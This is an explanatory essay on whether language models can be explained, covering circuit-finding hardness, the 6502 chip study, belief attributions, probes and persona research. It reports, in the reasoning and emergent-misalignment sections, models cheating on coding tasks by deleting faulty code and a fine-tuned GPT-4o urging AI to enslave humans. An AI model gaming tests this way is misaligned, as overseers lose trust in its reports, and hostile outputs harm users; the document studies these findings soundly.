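A computer can sort a list without trying every order, so a large number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a problem hard. But Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. Although anyone can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, a method that always found one quickly would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which people have sought fast methods for decades. "Quickly" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Most computer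 scientists think no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

The problem stays hard even for networks with few layers, and no fast method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size. It gets harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input rather than one, because even checking a proposed circuit may then take too long. A related task is to explain a decision by finding the smallest part of the input that is enough to determine it. Adolfi and colleagues showed that this is hard even for a network with a single hidden layer.

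These worst-case results imply that no method will be fast on every network, but not that every network is difficult. Airlines schedule crews and engineers verify chip designs, although the general versions of those problems are just as hard. Researchers can use the same tools on the single-input version of the circuit problem, because it can be translated into satisfiability, a standard logic problem for which good software exists.

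A lot therefore depends on whether trained networks happen to be easy cases. Adolfi and colleagues accept that they could be, but think the evidence so far is against it, since current methods of finding circuits often give conflicting results or find circuits that fail on new inputs. That evidence seems fairly weak, because the methods might be poor. The proofs also cover only neuron-by-neuron searches of plain layered networks. Transformers contain such layers, so the results apply to the same kind of search there, but a search over fewer and larger parts might be manageable.

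An easier task is to find a circuit that works but isn't necessarily the smallest. Researchers can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, which takes at most as many steps as there are neurons. The circuit just before the last removal works and certainly needs the last neuron removed, though many of its other neurons may be useless. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal. They suggest this is why a well-known automated method, which removes components in much the same way, finds interesting circuits that are often bigger than necessary and unreliable beyond the inputs used to find them.

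Another drawback of small circuits is that several incompatible accounts may fit equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which counted circuits in tiny networks trained on logic gates, notes that the number of possible interpretations of a circuit grows exponentially with its size. But an analytical model doesn't have to be a minimal circuit, just as a theory of gases doesn't have to pick out particular molecules, so the hardness proofs rule out one general route to an explanation and leave others open.

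### A complete wiring diagram is not an explanation

Biologists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of the nervous system of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986. The worm's usual form has just 302 neurons, but nobody can derive its behaviour from the diagram alone. The comparison with language models is imperfect, because the diagram shows which neurons connect but not how each one responds to its inputs, and researchers know both for a language model.

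They also know both for a computer chip. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) used one, the MOS 6502, to test the methods of neuroscience. The 6502 is a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped its 3,510 transistors and written a simulator accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They could check their results against how the chip was known to work, which they could not do with a brain.

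Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain, so Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game. Those transistors do basic jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, which that game happened to need at that point, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong because only Donkey Kong fails without it.

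The other methods had similar problems. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although none of those examined had a direct role in setting it. A statistical search for patterns across all the transistors picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are real parts of the chip's operation, but finding them revealed little about how it processes information. Engineering students learn a much better account, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers.

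Jonas and Kording's experiment was a hard test in some ways, because they watched the chip only while it started up three games and couldn't give it simpler programs. They say the damage experiments might have meant more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Language model researchers can do something like this, because they can write whatever prompts they like. They can also copy activations from one prompt into the processing of another to see what changes, and have used this method to locate where some models store particular facts. But Quanta Magazine reports that researchers can sometimes change a model's information about a concept by editing a different place from where it appears to be stored.

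The main lesson of the chip study is probably that understanding a system takes the right concepts as well as data. Jonas and Kording had all the data they could want, at 1.5 gigabytes for every simulated second, and more wouldn't have helped. Engineers understand the chip because they already know what registers, adders and instructions are. Jonas and Kording remark that someone who understood binary numbers might look for an adder and find one. Nobody has a comparable list of things to look for in a language model. But the chip does have a short explanation, which the standard analyses missed, so if they fail on another system, that doesn't prove the system has no short explanation.

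### Models change before anyone explains them

Before transformers, most neural language models were recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and kept a running summary. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) point out in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* that transformers replaced recurrent networks before anyone had a theory of what those networks could and couldn't do. Researchers had learned to interpret the gates that control what a recurrent network keeps in its summary, but transformers have no such gates. Holtzman and colleagues imagine a "Newformer", a future design that would make today's methods obsolete in the same way.

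This argument is weaker against work that doesn't depend on a model's design. Findings about the structure of text, or about behaviour such as repeating phrases, can still hold when the design changes. The transformer has also lasted for years, so the methods made for it have had time to improve.

Holtzman and colleagues complained in 2023 that companies frequently withdrew models or changed them from one day to the next, so other researchers might be unable to repeat an experiment. Researchers can rarely train a comparable model themselves. In 2022, the computing needed to train a model at the level of GPT-3, which was already two years old, cost roughly half a million dollars. Retraining a model with one thing changed would often be the best way to find out why it does something, but researchers can afford to do this repeatedly only with small models, and they then have to hope that the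 answer holds for large ones.

Companies have also become less open about how they make their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100, gives an average of 40, down from 58 the year before. Companies disclosed least about their training data and the computing they used for training. The two averages aren't strictly comparable. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored some companies for the first time, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney. Whatever the trend, the low score for training data matters here because, if behaviour depends on the structure of that data, someone who has all of a model's parameters but none of its training text lacks much of what a theory would need.

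Researchers' incentives may also be a problem. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, have helped the field advance quickly by giving everyone the same target, but a higher score doesn't show what the model did differently. Holtzman and colleagues think that benchmarks can hint at new behaviour, for example when a model does well on one test and badly on a similar one, but that someone still has to read the outputs to identify it. Simon and colleagues warn newcomers that researchers feel pressure to add a practical improvement to a scientific paper, and that conferences tend to reward technical difficulty over simple insight. Both groups want more work of the kind they do, and neither measures how much explanation the field has lost because of these incentives.

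### Which obstacles could go

Some of the obstacles could be removed without any new discovery. Companies could disclose their data at any time, though they have commercial reasons not to. They could also keep old models available to researchers, and universities and funders could reward explanation more.

Superposition is harder to remove. A bigger network may use its extra room to store more features rather than to separate the ones it has. Developers could try to build networks that keep features apart, and Sharkey and colleagues list making models easier to decompose among the field's open problems. Such a model would probably store less for its size, and few companies would choose to sell it.

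If computer scientists are right that no efficient algorithm exists for NP-complete problems, finding minimal circuits will always be hard. Faster computers would barely help, because each extra neuron doubles the number of possible sets of neurons. Researchers can avoid this difficulty only by looking for something other than the smallest circuit, or by showing that trained networks have some structure that makes the search easier. Models will also lack a design document for as long as developers train them instead of writing them.

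The theory of data is the hardest to judge. Simon and colleagues include it among the problems they expect a theory of learning to solve within the next decade. They answer the objection that people have already been trying for decades by arguing that large networks are recent, that experiments on them are cheap and quick, and that other sciences took just as long. These replies are reasonable, but they give no particular reason to think that human writing has a short description.

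Some research groups publish smaller language models with the training text and saved versions from many points in training. Researchers who study these models don't face secrecy or the withdrawal of models, and they can repeat the training much more cheaply. They have learned a good deal about when particular abilities appear, but they can't derive a model's answer to a new prompt either. If the leading companies were more open, outsiders could test their ideas on better models, but researchers would still have to develop those ideas.

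## Do words such as "believes" and "reasons" describe what models do?

People use words such as "believes" and "wants" to predict what complicated things will do without knowing how they work. If a colleague believes that a meeting starts at three and wants to be on time, she will probably leave her desk a few minutes before. Most people talk about language models in the same way, saying that a chatbot knows a fact or has misunderstood a question. These words are short and familiar, and the predictions are often right, so people use these words when they have no better description.

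*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses an experiment in which researchers edited a language model called GPT-J so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" instead of "Paris". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. Someone told only that the model now "believes" the tower is in Rome could have predicted that advice without knowing which parameters had changed. But they would also have wrongly expected the model to complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". So "believes" was a compact description from which people could predict some new outputs correctly but not others, and they could not have told from the word alone which predictions would fail.

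### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and assuming that it will act accordingly. People who play chess against a computer assume that the program wants to win and will notice an undefended queen, and they don't need to know its code to do so. Dennett thought that if people can reliably predict a system in this way over a wide range of cases, it really does have beliefs, because he thought that having beliefs is just being predictable in this way.

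If Dennett is right, whether a model believes something depends on how well attributing that belief to it predicts its behavior. However, this approach assumes that the system is rational, so it gives little help with odd mistakes. For example, GPT-4 had more trouble counting letters when there were 29 than when there were 30, a result of its training objective. Someone who assumed that GPT-4 wanted to count correctly and knew how would have no reason to expect this.

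### Shanahan's warning

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) accepts the intentional stance as a harmless shorthand for most machines. People say that a phone thinks it is in the car park, but nobody tries to argue with it. He worries that because chatbots are so fluent, users and researchers will forget they are using shorthand and assume the machine has the other capacities that go with human belief.

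Shanahan imagines Alice asking her friend Bob, and then a simple chatbot, which country is south of Rwanda. Both answer Burundi. Bob knows who is asking and why, and if Alice doubted him, he could look at a map and change his mind. The network inside the chatbot computes which words are likely to come next in human writing. Shanahan argues that knowing "Burundi" is a likely next word is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The same network continues "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", which states no fact about the world.

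Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and people came to track the truth about many things as a by-product. A network might likewise predict text better by keeping track of which statements are true. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this mistake the "Re-description Fallacy", because the argument only restates the model's task. The objection seems right, but it shows only that models might have something like beliefs.

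Shanahan leaves open whether an AI system could have beliefs. He thinks it would need to be able to check its statements against the world and revise them. In his view, a network can't do this alone, but a larger system containing one perhaps could. The 2022 systems that looked things up or controlled robots seemed too limited to him. Many current assistants search the web, run programs and correct themselves after seeing the results, so his argument about a simple question-answering system doesn't apply to them as easily.

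His practical warning is more convincing, because psychological words do bring in expectations based on humans. Millière and Buckner describe a researcher who gave GPT-3 a standard test of whether children understand that other people can have false beliefs. GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds, but its performance dropped sharply when another researcher made small changes to the stories that should not have mattered. Psychologists can infer a general ability from a child's score because they know a lot about how children develop, but they have no comparable background for a language model. Newer models may well cope with the altered stories, but psychologists would still lack that background for them.

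### Whether models reason

Shanahan finds it harder to say whether models reason. Logic doesn't depend on what the words mean. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, and nobody needs access to the world to see this. So a model's lack of contact with the world doesn't rule out reasoning, though it might rule out belief.

Shanahan questions what produces the steps in a model's argument. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed rules, produces each line by applying a rule of logic to earlier lines. A language model may write the same lines because they resemble arguments in its training text. The two programs could give the same answers on a thousand problems and different answers on the next. Shanahan would therefore fully trust the model's arguments only if someone found a mechanism inside it that followed the logic.

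Many newer models write out intermediate notes before they answer. Jeffrey reports in *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* that researchers have read these notes and caught models cheating, for example by deleting faulty code rather than fixing it. The notes can therefore be useful evidence of what a model is doing, but they may not be a full record of what produced the answer. In July 2026, Quanta Magazine described the science of AI reasoning as far from settled.

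### Characters instead of minds

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) suggest applying words such as "believes" and "wants" to the character a chatbot plays, as we might apply them to Hamlet, rather than to the network. Before the conversation, the chatbot's developers insert a hidden passage describing a helpful, knowledgeable assistant. The network then continues the text in a way that suits this character, much as it would continue a play.

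Shanahan and colleagues think a language model is less like an actor who knows the part in advance than an improviser who hasn't settled on one. They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions. The person answering normally thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot in that role answers each question consistently with its earlier answers, but needn't have chosen an object. If the player gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot might name a teapot. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name something else that fits all the answers equally well. Someone who assumed the chatbot had an object in mind from the start would not expect this.

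So the role-play account lets us predict behavior that we would get wrong if we took "thinks of" in its ordinary sense. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the prediction may not hold for a system that writes private notes, which could record its object at the start and then give the same answer each time. They were also mainly describing networks before any training on ratings or solved problems. Later training makes one character much more likely than the rest, and the account doesn't cover how stable that character will be.

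### What would count as a belief inside a model

Economists can find out what people believe by offering bets. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this doesn't work on a language model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. Researchers can instead look inside the model, often with a probe, which is a small separate program trained to detect some property from a network's activations. To look for beliefs, they train a probe to detect whether the model has just processed a true sentence or a false one.

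Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling what a probe finds belief-like, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Condition | What it requires | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer | It marks "Paris is the capital of France" as false |
| Coherence | It respects logic and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence | It marks a sentence and its negation as both true |
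| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works for every subject | It works for numbers but not for cities |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Changing it makes no difference to what the model writes |

Herrmann and Levinstein show why accuracy isn't enough, using a probe built by other researchers. The probe was right over 80 per cent of the time on a set of common facts written without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, about the same as guessing. The probe had found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, rather than truth itself.

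Coherence has a similar weakness. Researchers can check whether a probe's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to one even when nobody knows if the statement is true, as with "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even". But a probe that tracks whether most Westerners believe a statement can pass much the same checks as one that tracks whether it is true, so a coherent probe may be tracking popular opinion.

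Use is the condition that connects a belief to behaviour. Chalmers describes a network trained on the board game Othello, in which a probe could detect whether a square held a black or a white piece. When researchers changed the activations from the pattern for black to the pattern for white, the network chose moves that suited a white piece. This is much better evidence of use than the probe's accuracy alone. However, it comes from a small domain where every fact is the colour of a square, and nobody has shown that a single representation of truth meets all four conditions across everything a large language model writes about.

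### Chalmers's log of thoughts

Chalmers wants researchers to interpret AI systems by their propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it will rain today, and an attitude is a relation to it, such as believing it, wanting it or thinking it 25 per cent likely. He argues that finding which concepts are active isn't enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Researchers also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, because a system that expects a war is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

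He proposes a program that would keep a running log of another system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80 per cent confidence, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. The log would have to be limited to active or important attitudes, because anyone who believes that it is raining is arguably also committed to "it is raining or the moon is cheese" and to endless similar statements.

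A log like this would come close to an analytical model, since one could derive the queen move from the two lines before it. Current methods are far from producing one. The technique behind the Eiffel Tower edit handles one fact at a time and seems to treat "cheese" and "fromage" separately. Most probes test only for propositions that somebody has already thought of. One newer method uses separate probes to detect names and countries, and another to match them. It can report that Greg lives in Italy without having been trained on that sentence, but it covers only a few kinds of fact. Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

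He also expects that researchers will need to refine or replace "belief" and "desire". He is willing to say that a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal, which avoids an argument about whether it has a mind. Using the words this loosely makes the project easier to start, but it also makes the project's requirements easier to meet. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that the categories in an explanation can look like the model's own concepts when in fact the person explaining supplied them. If a log had to express everything as beliefs and goals, its entries could look tidy even though the system wasn't organised that way.

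### What a model believes about bananas

An experiment at Anthropic has become a popular example of this problem. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports that Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and another to confirm that the sentence "Bananas are yellow" is true, and that the two aren't connected. Josh Batson of Anthropic compares asking what the model really thinks to asking what a book really thinks when one page praises pizza and another praises pasta. Jeffrey gives a different version, in which the model handles "bananas are yellow" and "bananas are red" as different kinds of problem.

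Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) report a matching experiment in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, but make more cautious claims. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, whether the colour of a banana is yellow. It answered yes, and when they changed "yellow" to "red" it answered no. They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did.

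Instead, they found two groups of attention heads that respond to how well the colour and the fruit go together. When the colour is yellow, the "concordance" heads attend strongly to the word "banana" and activate a feature for plausible properties of things, which leads to a yes. When the colour is red, the "discordance" heads attend strongly to "banana" and activate a feature for statements that don't fit, which leads to a no. To test this, Kamath and colleagues kept the question about yellow but weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the input to these heads. The answer changed from yes to no.

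The same heads helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The model used a feature for numbers five apart, which matched the 5 in the question, and seemed not to calculate the sum first. Kamath and colleagues call their account of the heads preliminary, and say they don't yet know how many kinds of statement the heads can check.

This finding shows that checking an answer can work differently from producing one, but not that the two mechanisms are unconnected. It also isn't obviously a problem for saying that models have beliefs. Kamath and colleagues point out that people can see that 24 × 4 isn't 1,023,331 without working out the product, and we still say that those people have beliefs about arithmetic. If a model says that bananas are yellow and also agrees with that statement when asked, "it believes bananas are yellow" correctly predicts both answers.

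The word "believes" would be inaccurate if a model could deny a claim but still answer questions as though it were true. Researchers could test this by altering attention heads so that the model denies that bananas are yellow, and then asking it what colour bananas are. If it still answered "yellow", researchers would need two terms, perhaps "recalls" and "endorses", where people normally need one. Models do sometimes contradict themselves in ordinary use, plausibly because separate mechanisms are involved, but the banana experiment would not show how often that happens.

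### Emergent misalignment

"Persona", meaning a coherent character whose traits show in a model's outputs, has had a harder test. In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and receives code with a security flaw, without any warning. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, about 20 per cent of its answers were harmful or hostile, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous suggestions to someone who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent, so most answers were still normal.

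Control models trained on secure code showed no such change, and those trained on the same insecure code showed little or none when the user in the training examples had asked for it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the result, which apparently depended on whether the reply looked like a betrayal of the user. The team also compared these models with one trained to go along with harmful requests. That model complied with such requests far more often, but it rarely gave hostile answers to innocent questions.

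Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, including the real ones. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. A version of the work published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported harmful answers in as many as half of cases with a more capable model.

### Explaining it with a persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), OpenAI researchers looked for the cause inside the model by using a sparse autoencoder to compare its activations before and after the bad training. One feature that became more active had previously responded most to text such as quotations from morally dubious characters, and they called it the toxic persona feature. Strengthening it in the original model produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the retrained model reduced them. Further training on a few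 hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the damage.

*Persona Vectors*, which researchers working with Anthropic published a month later, gives a recipe for measuring a trait that someone has chosen in advance, such as flattery or malice. They prompted a model to show the trait and prompted it again to avoid it, and subtracted one set of average activations from the other:

v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it)

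The result is a direction, like the arrows for French and legal text, and researchers can measure how far any activation lies along it. They used this measurement to score sets of training examples before training on them. Training tended to change the trait more when a set's replies lay further along the direction than the model's usual replies. The tests covered only a few traits, in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

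In February 2026, Anthropic researchers proposed a general account called the persona selection model. In this account, pretraining teaches a network to imitate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example is then evidence of what sort of character the assistant is.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this would explain the controls. Suppose the network starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the assistant is well-meaning rather than malicious, and that a malicious character is 100 times as likely as a well-meaning one to hand over flawed code without a warning. By Bayes' rule, one such example moves the odds to 99 to 100, or about even. If the user asked for flawed code for a class, both characters would be equally likely to supply it, and the odds would stay at 99 to 1.

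The calculation correctly predicts the direction of the change but not its size. It implies that after 6,000 examples the network should be practically certain that the assistant is malicious, yet about 80 per cent of the answers to the selected questions were still acceptable. Adding other characters, such as a careless programmer, or assuming that training changes the odds slowly could account for the difference, but with those adjustments the account could fit almost any percentage.

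### Whether "persona" predicted anything new

The persona selection model seems at first only to have named the result. The role-play account had been in print for nearly two years, and anyone could have inferred from it that a network trained to write a villain's code might also write a villain's opinions. Yet the result surprised researchers who had presumably heard of the idea. The security class control fits the persona selection model very well, but it can't count as a prediction because it came a year before the model.

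Later work provides better examples of prediction. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more broadly misaligned, and that telling them during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the broader misalignment. This applied the reasoning behind the security-class experiment to a new kind of training, but it also came before the full account. The scores in *Persona Vectors* are the clearest example, because researchers calculated them before training and used them to predict its effects. The idea of a persona suggested what to measure, but the predictions came from measuring a direction in the model's activations.

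They may also have measured something other than a character. A network could have a general tendency towards bad answers, and people might see a villain in the results because villains are familiar. A character's traits should go together as they do in fiction or in people, and should last through a long conversation. Researchers could test for this by predicting which traits a given kind of training should bring with it, including harmless ones such as sarcasm, and then checking whether the model has them.

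### When a psychological word is worth using

People often disagree about whether models "believe" or "reason" because they haven't said what they mean by those words. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls. One looks up past observations in a table and gets 83 per cent of a test right. The other uses the formula d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76 per cent. People who take "understands" to mean that a system scores well will say the table program understands better, while people who take it to mean that a system represents how distance depends on time will choose the formula program. Chen and colleagues don't choose between these meanings, but they ask anyone who says a system understands to state which meaning they intend and which system they are talking about, since a network alone may differ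 from the same network with web search or a person guiding it.

A reasonable rule is to use a psychological word for a model when one can say which system and behaviour it covers, and when it correctly predicts new cases that a plainer description would miss. "The model believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" meets this standard for travel advice, because it predicts the model's advice and "the model completes this sentence with Rome" does not. It fails for the prompt that starts with Rome, and anyone who uses the word should mention that. Saying that the model "has a malicious persona" adds little if it only means that a fifth of the answers were hostile, but it adds more if it also helps a developer identify which training data to leave out.

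Anyone who uses such a word should also drop any implications that hold for people but that nobody has tested in models. A model that "believes" something may not detect when it contradicts itself, and one that "thought of" an object may never have selected one. Some researchers prefer to coin new words, which have fewer human associations. But new words have to pass the same test, and people haven't had thousands of years of practice using them, as they have with "believes".

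## Can a model's behaviour be catalogued before it is explained?

Researchers can describe regularities in a model's outputs without using psychological terms or knowing their causes. For example, they might note that a model summarising an article about an unfamiliar person reuses that person's name correctly. Holtzman and colleagues argued in 2023 that thousands of papers had reported such tendencies, but that nobody had organised them into an account of what models do. Without such an account, people who study a network's internals don't know what they are trying to explain. Holtzman and colleagues compared this to researching organic chemistry with no knowledge of biology.

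In their view, open access to the models wouldn't fix this. Researchers still couldn't explain how ChatGPT writes a short story, because nobody can explain how anything, including a person, writes one.

### The Newformer

Holtzman and colleagues make their case with the Newformer, an imaginary successor to the transformer. A company releases it, and it beats every transformer on most benchmarks. It has no attention, and for some of its components nobody can calculate the effect of a small change in the usual way. The training data are public, but no laboratory, including the one that made the model, can afford to train it again. Smaller versions don't behave in the same interesting ways.

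A researcher who had spent years studying attention heads would have none to examine in the Newformer, but one with a list of transformer behaviours could start testing it the same day. They could check whether it also repeats phrases more often than its training text does, how many examples it needs in a prompt before it picks up a task, and whether it copies much of the original when a user asks for a paraphrase. Anyone who can send the model text and read the reply can run these tests.

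The story shows the weakness of explanations tied to one design, but not that descriptions of behaviour would last longer, since the Newformer might have none of the listed behaviours. Holtzman and colleagues think this very unlikely as long as developers train models to imitate what people produce. They also have a real example in copying from the prompt, which researchers have observed in both recurrent networks and transformers.

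### Behaviour as a rule

Holtzman and colleagues define a behaviour as a function from inputs to some feature of the output:

Model: M(x, r) = y

Behaviour: B(x) = f

Here x is the prompt, r is the set of random draws, y is the reply, and f is a prediction about one feature of the reply. The feature might be whether the model gets stuck in a repetition loop, writing the same phrase over and over. B can be much simpler than M because it predicts much less.

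They measure how much a rule explains by its mutual information with the model's output:

I(M; B) = H(M) − H(M | B)

H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(M) is the uncertainty about the reply before consulting the rule, and H(M | B) is the uncertainty that remains after consulting it.

Take repetition loops as the only feature of interest, and suppose that half of all prompts lead to one. The uncertainty at the start is then 1 bit. If a rule is right 90 per cent of the time for either outcome, the remaining uncertainty is

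−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

so the rule supplies about 0.53 of the 1 bit.

This measure is better than accuracy when one outcome is rare. If only one prompt in a hundred leads to a loop, someone who always predicts "no loop" is right 99 per cent of the time but provides no information. The 90 per cent rule would provide about 0.025 bits, because more than nine in ten of its warnings would be false alarms.

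### Why a copy of the model doesn't count

By this measure alone, nothing beats the model itself. If a program always picks the most probable token, so that nothing is left to chance, a copy of the model predicts every reply perfectly. Holtzman and colleagues call this a degenerate behaviour, since it brings nobody any closer to an explanation. They therefore look for the rule that makes this total as small as possible:

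|C(B)| + α·H(M | B)

|C(B)| is the number of bits needed to write the rule down, and α sets how much the remaining uncertainty matters. One can think of α as roughly the number of replies to be predicted.

Suppose the 90 per cent rule takes 100 bits to write down, and a more elaborate rule takes 1,000 bits but is right 95 per cent of the time, which leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty per prompt. Counting only uncertainty about loops, the totals are:

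| Number of prompts (α) | Short rule | Long rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 bits | 1,286 bits |
| 10,000 | 4,790 bits | 3,864 bits |

The extra detail is useful only to someone who needs to predict behaviour on many prompts. A copy of a model with 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, would take more than a trillion bits, so it would score worse than either rule here. It could still score better if α were large enough, and the formula doesn't specify α or the language for writing the rules. The formula is better read as a statement of the goal than as a procedure for finding explanations. Holtzman and colleagues themselves say that the problem is more fundamental than a missing formalism.

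They call a model that predicts another model's behaviour a metamodel. A good one would work on kinds of prompt that nobody had used to build it. (The word now has other uses too: *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) applies it to forecasting a model's activations.)

### From copying to induction heads

A model's summary often has to include names that were not in its training data. In 2017, researchers built a copying mechanism into a recurrent network so that it could handle such names. The designers of the transformer added no such mechanism. They let each token draw on all the earlier ones mainly so that training would run faster on parallel chips. Yet in 2019 other researchers noticed that transformers could copy new names correctly.

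According to Holtzman and colleagues, this observation led researchers to look for the cause, and they found attention heads that copy earlier tokens. Studying those led them to induction heads, which find an earlier place in the text that resembles the current one and make whatever came next there more likely. After "Mrs Plonk opened the door. Mrs", an induction head raises the probability of "Plonk". These heads can match abstract patterns as well as exact words, and they appear to be responsible for much of a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. An observation about names in summaries therefore helped researchers explain a far more general ability, which scores on a summarisation benchmark probably would not have done.

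Holtzman and colleagues contrast cataloguing behaviour first with work that began with models' internals. Researchers found that the vectors (lists of numbers) inside language models tend to point in similar directions. Several groups treated this as a defect and tried to correct it before anyone had linked it to a fault in the output. Later studies suggest that the pattern may be harmless or even helpful.

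Two episodes chosen by people arguing for a position can't establish a general rule about how research should proceed. But the researchers who worked out how a small transformer did clock arithmetic also knew what it was computing before they knew how it did so.

### Deriving behaviour from the training task

Rules about behaviour can come from theory as well as observation. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) derived theirs from the training objective. GPT-4 counted letters better when the right answer was a common string, as their analysis predicted. The analysis also predicts that a model will do better when the task is common in its training text, and that the probability of the input will affect performance too, but less often.

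Their main example was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". A person who can decode a shift of 3 can also decode a shift of 2. Nearly all examples on the web use a shift of 1, 3 or 13. A shift of 1 is the simplest illustration, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of messages with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, but only 2 per cent with a shift of 2. It scored below 3 per cent on all 22 less common shifts.

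GPT-4 did better on cipher shifts of 1 and 3 than on 13, even though 13 was by far the most common shift in the web text that McCoy and colleagues counted. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of shifts.

To vary the probability of the answer, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the words. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and finally "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" With the sentences encoded using a shift of 13, GPT-4 scored 51 per cent on the originals and 13 per cent on the shuffled versions, as mentioned earlier.

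The mistakes are perhaps better evidence than the scores, because a general weakness at ciphers would explain low scores but not mistakes that favour probable text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, extended the tests to five models and examined their wrong answers. When GPT-4 decoded a sentence about names being "chanted for security reasons", it wrote "changed", the more likely word. It once decoded a message with a shift of 10 as Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Under Bayes' rule, we would expect this from a network that can barely read the message, because famous quotations are very probable text.

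The results also matched the prediction about inputs. Input probability made little difference on most tasks, but it had a large effect when models had to give the birthdays of public figures, which nobody can work out from a name.

### Retests on reasoning models

These predictions are based on pretraining, so they might no longer hold for models that are trained further. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in hidden text before it answers. The model decoded 92 per cent of the most probable messages and 47 per cent of the least probable.

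That is much better than GPT-4, but the rule was no less useful for o1-preview. If half the messages came from each group, knowing a message's group would provide about 0.13 bits of information on whether GPT-4 had decoded it correctly, compared with 0.19 bits for o1-preview.

The frequency of a task seemed to matter less. The new model did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks, but its scores were often too close to 100 per cent for a difference to show. When McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by using only words that start with "i", the model did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, although it got nearly all of both right. On three other pairs of tasks, it used almost the same number of tokens for the common and rare versions.

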